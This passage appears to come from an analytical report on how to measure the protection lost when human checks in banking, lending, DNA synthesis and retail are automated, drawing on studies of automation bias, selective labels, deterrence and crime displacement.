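Testing how staff follow up a doubtful DNA order is harder than testing the screening software. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, compares three ways to assess DNA providers. A proficiency test, such as NIST's monthly one, doesn't show how staff follow up a doubtful order or whether they report it. An audit can cover every part of the process, including record-keeping, but the auditor depends on the provider's policies and on what staff wrote down. In a stress test, a third party places orders through the ordinary channel, so this method comes closest to the provider's real work.

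Stress tests are also the hardest to arrange. The testers need customer names, businesses and delivery addresses, and a suspicious order might prompt a report to the FBI. Mackelprang wants assurances from the FBI that would protect the testers and avoid wasting agents' time. A bank that plants test requests in its own system has a smaller version of this problem, because it needs someone who can identify a request as a test before money moves or a colleague calls the police.

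The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the American Congress, has tested the federal health insurance marketplace unannounced, using fictitious applicants. The marketplace approved subsidised cover for all four applicants for 2024, according to GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025). For 2025, 18 of 20 had obtained cover as of September, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025). The weakness isn't new, since similar tests from 2014 to 2016 had broadly consistent results.

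GAO calls its results illustrative and says they can't be generalised to everyone enrolled. Even so, a sound check would hardly ever approve 18 false applicants out of 20. So a test this small can reveal a serious weakness, but it would take many more cases to show that a check works.

### How many cases a claim needs

If the software stops all ten harmful requests in a test, it could still have a high miss rate. Software that misses 26 per cent of such requests would stop all ten about one time in twenty, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the test rules out only miss rates above about 26 per cent.

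The calculation assumes that each case has the same chance, *p*, of being missed and that the cases are independent. The chance of no misses in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For 59 cases, the bound is about 5 per cent, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Dividing 3 by *n* gives a good approximation of the bound.

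| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful cases needed, with no misses |
| --- | --- |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

A single miss raises the number of test cases needed for the 5 per cent claim from 59 to 93. The tester should fix the number of cases in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the score looks good will eventually get a good score by luck.

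Independent test cases are hard to get. Fifty-nine versions of the same romance fraud, with different names and sums, are closer to one case than to 59, because software that misses one will probably miss the others. Most institutions don't have 59 distinct harmful cases on file, so they have to invent some. The result then applies only to the kinds of wrongdoing they thought of.

### What past cases leave out

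Institutions often don't know how their past cases would have turned out. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It is worse when the people deciding relied on things that aren't in the file, such as how nervous a customer seemed.

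*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how badly AI models trained on tested patients can perform on untested ones. Doctors confirm acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, with an invasive test that they give only to some patients. The researchers trained three models on heart tracings from tested patients. They scored each model on how often it ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested ones.

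They did worse than chance because some forms of the disease don't show on a tracing. A doctor who sees a normal tracing orders the test only if something else worries her, such as the patient's symptoms. Tested patients with normal tracings are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and a model given only the tracings can learn to treat a normal one as a sign of disease.

Some of the drop could come from a change in measurement, because for untested patients the researchers had to use serious heart problems or death within 30 days as a stand-in for missed disease. But models trained on forms of the disease that do show on a tracing still scored between 0.680 and 0.709, which suggests that this change doesn't explain the whole drop.

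A bank could make the same mistake. If its tellers investigated small withdrawals only when the customer looked terrified, most of the ones they investigated might be frauds. Software trained on the records of those investigations could learn that small sums are suspicious, and it would do well on the old cases but badly on new ones.

Better statistics can fill only part of this gap. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers how to compare an algorithm with people who saw more than the records contain. For some measures of error, the records narrow the answer to a range. A single figure requires further assumptions, including that the recorded information explains why some outcomes are known and others are not.

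A bank can instead collect the missing information while it still has its staff. Tellers can write down what made them ask a question. The bank can run the new software alongside them for a few months, without letting it act on payments, and study each payment that the tellers stopped but the software would have made. For warning signs that never appear in a file, the bank can send in actors, as Bailey and DeLiema did in their study of gift card sales.

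Past cases also come from people who faced the old check. Some people who want something they shouldn't have will change their behaviour when the check changes, so a good score on old cases may not last. Nobody can fully test for this in advance. An institution can stop using old cases the developer has seen, repeat the test after each software update, and ask authorised testers to write new cases. It should share detailed results only with people who need them to fix the system.

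### Adding a human reviewer

When institutions doubt software, they often have a person approve its decisions. That person may rely too much on the software's output and discount information that contradicts it, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias. The report notes that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 American pharmacists to look at pictures of filled bottles and reject any that held the wrong drug. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with advice from an AI system. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right only 79 per cent of the time. Half the pharmacists also saw how confident the system was.

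| Situation | No advice | Advice only | Advice with confidence shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong drug, AI rightly advises rejecting it | 81.2% rejected | 91.8% rejected | 96.1% rejected |
| Wrong drug, AI wrongly advises accepting it | 81.2% rejected | 76.7% rejected | 83.3% rejected |
| Right drug, AI wrongly advises rejecting it | 94.6% accepted | 81.2% accepted | 86.2% accepted |

Good advice clearly helped. The effect of wrong advice to accept a drug is uncertain, because each pharmacist saw only two bottles with that advice, and the 76.7 and 83.3 per cent are 23 and 25 decisions out of 30. The last row is based on much more data and shows that the software's false alarms can lead people to refuse legitimate requests.

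Training people to question AI doesn't necessarily protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The doctors given these errors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Because the scores average all six cases, the drop on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell from this trial whether flawed advice was worse than none.

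*Augmentation or erosion* describes an older mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. The researchers gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to build their trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

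*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower rate among medical experts who examined tissue samples and gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one. In another 29, the advice corrected their mistake. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone was higher. Time pressure didn't make the experts give in more often, but when they gave in under time pressure, their errors were larger.

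Experts may also defer less to AI when they are doing their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that suited their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which an analysis of doctors' notes didn't reliably distinguish those who had received the chatbot's assessment from those who hadn't. This suggests the doctors weren't simply copying it, but doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

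An institution therefore can't assume that its reviewers will or won't defer to the software. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow an AI system's advice whether or not its designers had programmed it for fairness. Reviewers add little protection if they follow good and bad advice equally often.

### Testing whether reviewers ever overrule the software

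How often reviewers overrule the software is easy to count but hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that the software is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it. A high rate does not prove that the reviewers are careful either. In the DNA example, a reviewer who approved every flagged order without reading it would overrule the software 2,010 times and be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

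*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends adding known errors to reviewers' ordinary work. Some should be harmful requests that the software has approved, and others legitimate requests that it has flagged. For past cases, someone with enough time first establishes the right answer, and the tester then compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload. If reviewers do well in quiet conditions but badly under that workload, the institution should look at the workload before it blames their skill.

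The timing of these planted errors also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Some faults caused an automatic check to fail, while others were hidden and could be found only by looking closely. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults. They fixed 12 of 24 when the hidden fault came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a visible failure seems to make people alert only briefly. A tester who plants obvious errors close together may therefore find reviewers more alert than usual.

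Asking reviewers how confident they are is a poor substitute for a test. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. An institution could track how long its reviewers spend on each case, and be wary if they have only about a minute, as in the DNA customer study by Acelas and colleagues.

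Telling reviewers what they missed might help. Participants in the coding study saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, though practice could also explain the improvement. But researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people didn't learn to ignore an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

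Reviewers may also avoid refusing if it takes more work than approving. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Those who had to type the right figure when they rejected one made fewer corrections and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. But in a fraud check, a missed error may do far more harm than an unnecessary question. If a bank requires a long form for each refusal but only a click for each approval, it should test what happens when both take the same effort.

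A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors. Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors but only 31 per cent of errors they had to understand the rules to spot. Planted errors should therefore include some that take judgement to spot, or the test will overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

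A better display may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Another approach is to have reviewers decide before they see the software's advice. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) report mixed evidence for this in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, citing one study in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the advice came second and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse. In their own experiment with 50 pharmacists, trust in the AI fell most when it wrongly challenged a correct decision. A reviewer who loses trust this way might ignore the next challenge, even if it is right.

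### Signs of a check in name only

Some human checks are so weak that an auditor can find the problem before running a test. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asks in *Meaningful human involvement* whether a person can influence a decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The regulator looked at employers that use software to score job applicants. Most believed their managers made the decisions, but the evidence indicated that the software often did.

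In one of the regulator's examples, the software marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but he only glances at the red applicants before rejecting them. The regulator counts those rejections as automated, even though a person clicked the button. It also says that helping to design the software isn't enough, because that happens long before anyone decides about a particular applicant. In a fraud check, the auditor should check the requests marked green just as carefully, because those include the harmful ones the software missed.

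An auditor can ask a reviewer to show how she would stop a test payment. If she has to email another department and the payment goes out before it replies, she has no real power to refuse. Reid and colleagues warn about systems in which people can approve an action but can't meaningfully intervene. They want reviewers to be able to stop an AI agent, pause its work and undo steps that haven't yet taken effect.

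The auditor should also find out what happens when no reviewer responds to a request. If the system approves requests after a fixed time, it will approve more of them without review whenever the reviewers fall behind. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a limit on each reviewer's workload. When the queue exceeds that limit, the institution should slow the process, pause less important work or bring in more reviewers.

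Another warning sign is that reviewers have no way to escalate a case. A reviewer who can only approve or decline has to guess when unsure, and if her manager measures her by how quickly she clears the queue, she will probably approve. The auditor can check how many cases reviewers passed to someone else in the past month and what that person decided.

A sudden fall in refusals also needs an explanation. Suppose a bank's refusals drop from 40 a month to 6 after a software update. The new version may be refusing fewer honest customers, people with wrongful requests may have gone elsewhere, or the check may have stopped working. The bank can rerun its old seeded cases that week. If the software lets through harmful requests it used to stop, the bank should go back to the earlier version or have staff review the payments until it finds the fault.

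## Measuring the friction that was lost

Harm can rise even when an automated check stops a larger share of wrongful requests than the people it replaced, because there may be more such requests. A seeded test measures only how the check handles requests sent by testers. It doesn't measure how many real ones will arrive once asking takes two minutes on a phone, or how many people used to stay away because they would have had to ask a person.

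### Attempts, stop rate and average loss

The harm that gets past a check depends on three numbers:

Completed harm = attempts × (1 − stop rate) × average loss

Lost friction is the completed harm under the new arrangement minus the completed harm under the old one. Suppose a lender replaces its loan officers with an app, and some applicants invent their income. These figures for one year before and one year after are also invented:

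| | Loan officers | App |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Stop rate | 30% | 25% |
| Attempts that succeed | 700 | 1,125 |
| Average loss | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Completed harm | $3.5 million | $5.625 million |

Harm rises by $2.125 million. The lower stop rate accounts for $250,000 of that, because 50 more of the original 1,000 attempts succeed. The other $1.875 million comes from the 500 added attempts, three-quarters of which succeed. The split changes a little if we add the attempts before lowering the stop rate, but the added attempts still account for more than four-fifths of the rise.

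Now suppose the app stops half of all wrongful applications and would easily beat the loan officers in a test. With 1,500 attempts, it would still let through $3.75 million, $250,000 more than before. To keep harm at the old level, it would have to stop just over 53 per cent of attempts.

The average loss can change too. According to UK Finance, the average loss per case of British card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, partly because of one-time passcodes. There were over a million more cases in 2025 than in 2018, a rise of 44 per cent, but total losses were 11 per cent lower. A bank that counted only cases would think its checks were failing, and it would miss the rise in cases if it counted only losses.

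### People who never asked

Nobody can count the people a face-to-face check deters, but an experiment can compare how often people lie to a person and to a machine when given the same chance. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked people from two Zurich universities to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each winning toss paid 2 Swiss francs, or about $2. Some reported to a researcher on a voice call, and others typed their results into an online form.

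Honest reports would have averaged 50 per cent wins. Participants claimed about 54 per cent on the call and 62 per cent on the form. The researchers estimate cheating rates of 7.6 and 23.4 per cent from these figures. The researcher on the call asked no follow-up questions, couldn't tell whether anyone was lying and paid whatever the participant claimed. The stop rate was therefore zero in both groups, and the whole difference came from deterrence.

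A text chat with a researcher worked about as well as a call. A recording of the researcher's voice did little better than the form, so a human-sounding machine didn't have the same effect as a person.

In a second experiment, new participants chose between the call and the form, and about half chose each. Participants were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed in an earlier round. If a firm opens an automated channel beside a staffed one, its less honest customers may therefore move to the automated one. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could use this by auditing the automated channel more closely.

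The formula shouldn't use the threefold difference in cheating, because participants could gain only small sums and didn't risk punishment. Someone who lies on a loan application can gain much more and may go to prison. The first experiment also dates from 2013 and 2014, and its automated voice only played recorded messages.

Newer systems might deter more people. Biener and Waeber found that people were least honest when reporting to a conversational program that couldn't show any agency, and most honest when reporting to a human who could. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites studies in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that seemed aware of the situation than when they were alone, even though it couldn't intervene. An AI system that asks a sensible question about an application might restore some of the deterrence the loan officer provided, but the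 lender would have to measure how much.

Attempts may also keep growing after the change. During the pandemic, the American government's Paycheck Protection Program backed $793 billion in business loans. Private lenders made the loans, but the government bore the losses. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for signs of misreporting, such as unregistered businesses or implausibly high pay. The signs were concentrated at certain FinTech lenders, which use technology to handle applications. Suspicious lending by FinTech firms in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the programme.

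About 12 per cent of all the loans had at least one warning sign, compared with 23 per cent of FinTech loans, according to the McCombs School of Business's *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*. A later paper, *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2024), found evidence that the fraud spread between socially connected areas, which often used the same lenders. People may have told one another which lenders approved them, which would fit Mowshowitz's warning that people adjust slowly at first and then quickly.

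A warning sign doesn't prove fraud. The lenders also had little of their own money at risk, so the study can't isolate the effect of automation. Square and Intuit, both technology companies, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans, according to Financial Advisor's *Fintechs Found To Be Much More Likely To OK Suspicious PPP Loans*. Another lender, Capital Plus, objected that the study had counted loans the company never made.

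### What the everyday figures miss

Firms rarely know how many wrongful attempts they face, so they track figures that are easier to collect. All of these figures can look good while harm grows.

Refusals per thousand requests are easy to count but hard to interpret, because they depend on how many people try to cheat as well as on how good the check is. If the lender in the example receives 100,000 applications every year and refuses only wrongful ones, its refusals rise from 3 to 3.75 per thousand even though its check has become worse. Refusals can also fall because fewer people are trying to cheat. To distinguish a change in the check from a change in cheating, the lender needs an estimate of how many applications were wrongful, which it could get by thoroughly investigating a random sample.

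If more people abandon a loan application when the app asks about their income, the question may be deterring liars, or honest applicants may be unable to find a payslip. The lender could call some of them to ask why they stopped, and check whether they came back through another channel. A count of abandoned applications still leaves out everyone who never started applying, including those who would once have been afraid to face a loan officer.

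Time to completion usually improves, since saving time is often the reason for automating. But the average can hide the loss of a check. Suppose a bank serves 990 out of 1,000 customers in three minutes each, and staff spend 40 minutes questioning each of the ten doubtful ones. The average is about 3 minutes 22 seconds. If the bank stops questioning anyone and the doubtful cases also take three minutes, the average drops by only 22 seconds, even though the check is gone. The bank should measure the time taken by doubtful requests separately.

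The number of reports filed with the police or a regulator measures how often a person or program was suspicious, but not whether the money stayed in the account. Software can file thousands of accurate reports on payments it has already made. A fall in reports may only mean that the staff who used to write them have left.

Confirmed losses are the closest measure of the harm in the formula, but they are recorded late. UK Finance's members log a fraud when they confirm it, which for an investment or romance fraud can be years after the first payment. In the first year after a change, some of the confirmed losses will come from payments made under the old check, and some of the new system's failures won't yet have been discovered.

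Many losses also go unreported. Researchers tested a mock impostor scam, involving a fake government agency, on older adults who had agreed to take part in research on ageing. More than 30 per cent engaged with it in some way, according to ABA Banking Journal, which suggests that studies based on victims' own reports miss many vulnerable people. But people can engage with a scam without losing money, so the experiment doesn't measure how much fraud those reports miss.

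Complaints about false refusals don't count the honest customers who give up quietly or go elsewhere. A check that refuses nobody also leads to no such complaints, so a fall in complaints proves little by itself. If complaints and refusals both fall while confirmed losses stay level for several years, the new check is probably making fewer mistakes. If losses rise instead, the check may have stopped refusing people.

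### What published statistics say about prevented fraud

A figure for prevented fraud has the same weakness as a count of refusals. In the lender's example, the loan officers stopped 300 attempts worth $1.5 million and the app stopped 375 worth $1.875 million. The lender could truthfully announce that it had prevented 25 per cent more fraud in the year its losses rose by 61 per cent. Readers need to see the losses prevented alongside the losses incurred.

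UK Finance publishes both for unauthorised fraud, such as the use of a stolen card. It is a trade body, so these are industry figures, not official statistics. Two of its categories show why both numbers matter:

| Type of fraud | Prevented in 2025 | Lost in 2025 | Share prevented, 2024 | Share prevented, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards | £1,333 million (up 12%) | £595 million (almost unchanged) | 67% | 69% |
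| Online, phone and mobile banking | £240 million (down 10%) | £104 million (down 27%) | 65% | 70% |

Banks stopped a larger share of attempted card fraud, but losses stayed the same because the value of attempts rose by about 8 per cent. If the share prevented had stayed at its 2024 level, losses would have been about £46 million higher. In remote banking, banks also stopped a larger share of attempted fraud, but the amount they prevented fell because the value of attempts fell.

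These figures cover the value of attempts but not their number, because UK Finance counts a case only when someone has lost money. They also can't include anyone who decided not to try.

UK Finance puts losses from authorised payment fraud at £576.4 million in 2025 but publishes no total for prevented losses. In a foreword to its report, BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, says that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62 per cent in 2025. Completed cases of authorised fraud across UK Finance's members rose by only 7 per cent. Banks may have stopped a larger share of these frauds than the year before, but the two figures cover different firms and may define a scam differently, so we can't calculate a stop rate from them.

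An Australian regulator has published an estimate of how much authorised fraud banks stop, though only for one period. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission reviewed the country's four largest banks in 2023 and found that they detected and stopped about 13 per cent of scam payments, according to *Fewer branches, more scams*, an article on an Australian consumer finance site. Customers bore 96 per cent of the losses. The banks may do better now, and repeating the estimate every year would show whether they do.

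### Finding the comparison case

The lender's last year with loan officers only approximates what would have happened if it had kept them, because fraud might have increased anyway. The total number of British fraud cases rose by 11 per cent in 2025, so if a bank automated a check that January and then saw 11 per cent more fraud, the automation might not have caused any of the increase.

A staggered introduction gives a better comparison. Suppose a bank automates 20 branches this year and 20 similar ones next year. During the first year, losses rise from $50,000 to $80,000 at each automated branch and from $50,000 to $65,000 at each of the others. The bank would attribute $15,000 a branch to the change, because losses also rose by $15,000 at the branches it hadn't automated. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The studies comparing American states with and without prescription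 monitoring use a similar method, but states choose when to act. A bank can draw lots to decide which branches go first, so that managers don't start with the quietest ones.

Because this method compares completed losses, it captures deterrence without counting the people who stayed away. It can mislead if fraudsters move between the two groups of branches. If $10,000 of fraud shifts from each staffed branch to an automated one, the gap between them grows by $20,000, even though there is no new fraud. The bank should also look at its total losses and choose comparison branches that the same offenders are unlikely to use.

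Randomised delays can test one part of a check. A bank could hold a random half of its risky payments until someone has spoken to the customer, and give the other half the usual checks. Nobody would lose any existing protection. The bank would then follow both groups for several months to see whether customers paid the fraudster later.

The bank would need to restrict such a trial to payments that already look risky. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and the bank divides a million payments into two equal groups, it can expect about 50 frauds in the group without the delay. A delay that prevented 30 per cent of frauds would leave 35 in the other group, and chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size. If the bank's software can pick out 100,000 payments of which one in 100 is fraudulent, and the bank divides those equally, it can expect 500 frauds without the delay and 350 with it.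 Chance would be very unlikely to produce that gap.

A fraudster can't know in advance which payments the bank will delay, so the number of attempts should be about the same in both groups. The trial would therefore measure the stop rate but not deterrence. To measure both, the bank would have to randomise whole branches or towns and wait long enough for people to learn what had changed.

Where an institution won't randomise, researchers can sometimes use a cut-off in its rules instead. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) studied a warning that a large Danish bank sent only to customers over 40. Customers just above and just below that age should be similar in other ways, so comparing them is fair. Age works well as a cut-off because customers can't change it to avoid a check.

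### Branch closures and self-checkout

Researchers sometimes study what happens after a business removes a human check for its own reasons, such as by closing a bank branch. Phua, Wei and Yu (2025), in *Grand Theft Identity*, found that branch closures increased identity theft in the United States, particularly in more vulnerable communities. Banks often close branches where the local economy is already struggling, and those places may have more fraud for other reasons, so the study used two natural experiments to isolate the effect of the closures. After a closure, consumers spent more time on mobile apps and did more of their spending online, and unwanted calls and phishing attempts increased.

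This is evidence that attempts can grow when a branch closes. But most identity theft doesn't depend on a teller failing to question the victim, so the study measures the effect of pushing people online more than the loss of the teller's power to refuse. A more direct test would compare authorised payment fraud among customers whose branch closed and similar customers whose branch stayed open. Banks should already hold most of the records needed.

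A 2026 study of 39 retailers found that store losses rose by an average of 22 per cent in the first year after self-checkout arrived, according to the University of Leicester. Matt Hopkins, a criminologist, led the study for ECR Retail Loss, an industry research group. The estimate comes from 1,300 test stores at eight grocery retailers, where losses rose by 0.26 percentage points, according to *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026), a blog post by Everseen, which sells checkout monitoring. The two figures imply that losses rose from about 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of sales.

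The study also found losses 33 per cent higher in stores with self-checkout than in those without, according to The Grocer. This is weaker evidence, because the two groups of stores may differ in size or location. Losses also tended to rise as a larger share of transactions went through the machines, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026). ECR Retail Loss' earlier *Self-Checkout in Retail* estimated the increase at about 0.01 percentage points of extra loss for every 1 per cent of sales by value that went through self-checkout. Such a steady relationship makes it more likely that self-checkout caused at least some of the loss.

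It's much less clear how much of the loss is due to wrongdoing. The Grocer describes the 22 per cent increase as theft, but the university says it includes honest mistakes, such as a barcode that didn't scan. Retailers' estimates of the share due to theft range from 6 to 80 per cent. If those shares applied to the increase, theft would account for about 1 to 18 of the 22 percentage points.

When a screen asks customers to check or rescan an item, they correct the problem in more than 80 per cent of cases. Many had presumably made a mistake, but some may have been trying to steal and thought the machine had detected it. Convenience Store reports that total losses are no higher now than in 2018 and takes this as a sign that the industry is learning to manage self-checkout.

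Retailers can do this research because stolen goods show up as missing stock. When a frightened customer buys gift cards for a fraudster at the same machine, the shop's stock and takings still match. The loss is recorded only if the customer reports it, and even then it probably won't appear in the shop's figures. None of the studies described here measured attempts, stop rate and average loss for a human check both before and after software replaced it.

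### When wrongdoing moves

Some of the lender's 500 extra attempts might have come from applicants who would otherwise have tried another lender. Suppose 200 did, and the other lender would have stopped 30 per cent of them. The remaining 140 would have caused $700,000 of harm there. The lender with the app still bears an extra $2.125 million, but the increase across both lenders is $1.425 million. The lender's shareholders would care about the $2.125 million, and a regulator would care about the $1.425 million.

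Criminologists have mostly studied displacement in the opposite situation, where somebody adds protection and offenders may go elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder in particular situations. The evaluations had looked 572 times for displacement or its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among places or targets the project didn't cover. They found displacement in 26 per cent of cases and diffusion in 27 per cent, according to the POP Center, which publishes guides for American police.

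In 13 studies with enough data to make the comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. Another review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, examined 43 studies covering larger areas and also found that displacement was uncommon.

A later review, *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from the British security research centre CREST, found signs of displacement more often, in 38 of 69 studies. It also found a diffusion of benefits in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it. Different counting methods may explain part of the gap between its displacement figure and the earlier 26 per cent. CREST counted a study if it found any displacement at all, whereas the 26 per cent is a share of separate examinations, and one study could contribute several. CREST also warns that many of the studies had designs too weak to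 show what caused the change.

Displacement is often partial because moving takes effort. The POP Center gives the example of a casual shoplifter, who is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. Fraud may be different, because people who commit it for a living have a strong reason to keep looking for opportunities, and distance matters little when they work by phone or online. The POP Center also notes that researchers may miss offenders who switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. The reviews therefore give good reason to doubt that all wrongdoing moves elsewhere, but a bank can't use them to work out what share of its fraud will move.

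Payment cards are a closer comparison. When many countries adopted chip cards in the 2000s, fraud in shops became harder and the rate of fraud on remote purchases rose sharply. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found no such surge when American banks began to adopt chips in 2015. On debit cards using the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, remote fraud rose from 14.3 cents per $100 spent in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, then by less than 2 cents over the next two years.

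Hayashi suggests two reasons. Fraud in American shops remained easier than in other countries, so offenders had less reason to switch to remote fraud. American companies had also adopted better protection for remote purchases by then. If the second reason is right, how much fraud moves depends partly on how well the alternative is protected.

The value of remote debit card fraud on those networks grew at least fivefold from 2011 to 2021. The fraud rate rose only slightly, but remote spending increased from $360 billion to $1.8 trillion.

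## Deciding which checks to keep and in what form

Once a bank has measured the harm from losing a human check, it has to decide what to do. It can remove the check for good, let software decide every request, let software decide routine requests and pass doubtful ones to a person, or have a person decide every request.

| Option | Who decides a doubtful request | Where it fits best |
| --- | --- | --- |
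| Remove the check | Nobody | Small losses that someone can recover, or a later check that catches the same wrongdoing |
| Automate it | Software | Clear rules, with all the relevant facts in the data |
| Automate it with human escalation | A person, after software has cleared the routine requests | Rare but serious harm among many ordinary requests |
| Keep a person | A person, who also sees the routine requests | Serious harm, few requests, and warning signs that appear only in conversation |

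Whether to keep a check, and in what form, depends on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, how rare harmful requests are, how much the check burdens legitimate users, and whether a later check would catch the same wrongdoing.

### Weighing a check against its cost

These considerations fit into one comparison. A check is worth having if:

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *h*

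The left side is the average harm the check prevents per request. Here *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* is the share of those that only this check would stop, and *L* is the loss from each harmful request that succeeds, after any recovery. On the right, *c* is the cost of checking a request, *f* is the share of legitimate requests that the check wrongly refuses or delays, and *h* is the cost to the customer each time that happens. The formula leaves out people who don't attempt a harmful request because they expect a check, so it understates the value of checks that deter them.

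Suppose a bank's customers make £20 payments to online shops, one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a check would stop 90 per cent of the fraud. The check would save an average of 0.18p per payment. If staff time cost £1 per payment, the check would cost more than 500 times what it saved. Software might do the check for 0.05p per payment but wrongly refuse one honest payment in 1,000. If each wrong refusal costs the customer £1, that adds an average of 0.1p per payment. The total of 0.15p is slightly less than the saving, so the bank should automate this check.

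If the bank could usually get half the stolen money back, the check would save only 0.09p per payment. The bank would then do better to remove the check and refund the victims. But a refund alone doesn't make a payment reversible, because the fraudster keeps the money and the bank takes the loss instead of the customer. The bank should also look at each customer's total, since fifty payments of £20 make a £1,000 loss.

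Suppose a DNA provider's software matches an order to a dangerous pathogen. Acelas and colleagues cite an estimate of £73 for checking the customer behind a flagged order. If the delay costs an honest laboratory another £200, each review costs about £273. If one flagged order in 200 is harmful and the reviewer stops 90 per cent of those, reviews are worthwhile when a harmful order would cause at least about £60,000 of damage on average.

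Even if only one flagged order in a million were harmful, that threshold would be about £300 million. Most people who placed a harmful order would probably fail to make anything dangerous with it. But if one in 1,000 harmful orders caused an epidemic that cost £1 trillion, the average damage from each would be £1 billion. The provider should therefore let software clear the orders that match nothing and have a qualified person decide the rest.

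The two cases also differ in how safely an institution can learn from a mistake. The bank can drop its check for a few months, watch the losses and restore it if they rise. A DNA provider can't experiment like this, because no later gatekeeper could undo an epidemic. The provider may also struggle to rehire expert reviewers once they have left.

Many decisions fall between these two. A widow who sends her savings to a man she met online may never get the money back, and the best evidence of fraud may be her own account of him. Few customers are in her position, so a bank can reasonably let software pick out payments like hers and have trained staff speak to the customers.

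### The case against keeping friction

An employee who is allowed to refuse customers on suspicion may also refuse them out of prejudice. A pharmacist may doubt a patient because of his race, or a teller may question old women but not young men. The customer seldom learns the real reason and can rarely prove it. An auditor can test software for prejudice by submitting the same request under different names and seeing whether the answer changes. Testing several hundred tellers this way is much harder, since each sees only a few doubtful customers a year.

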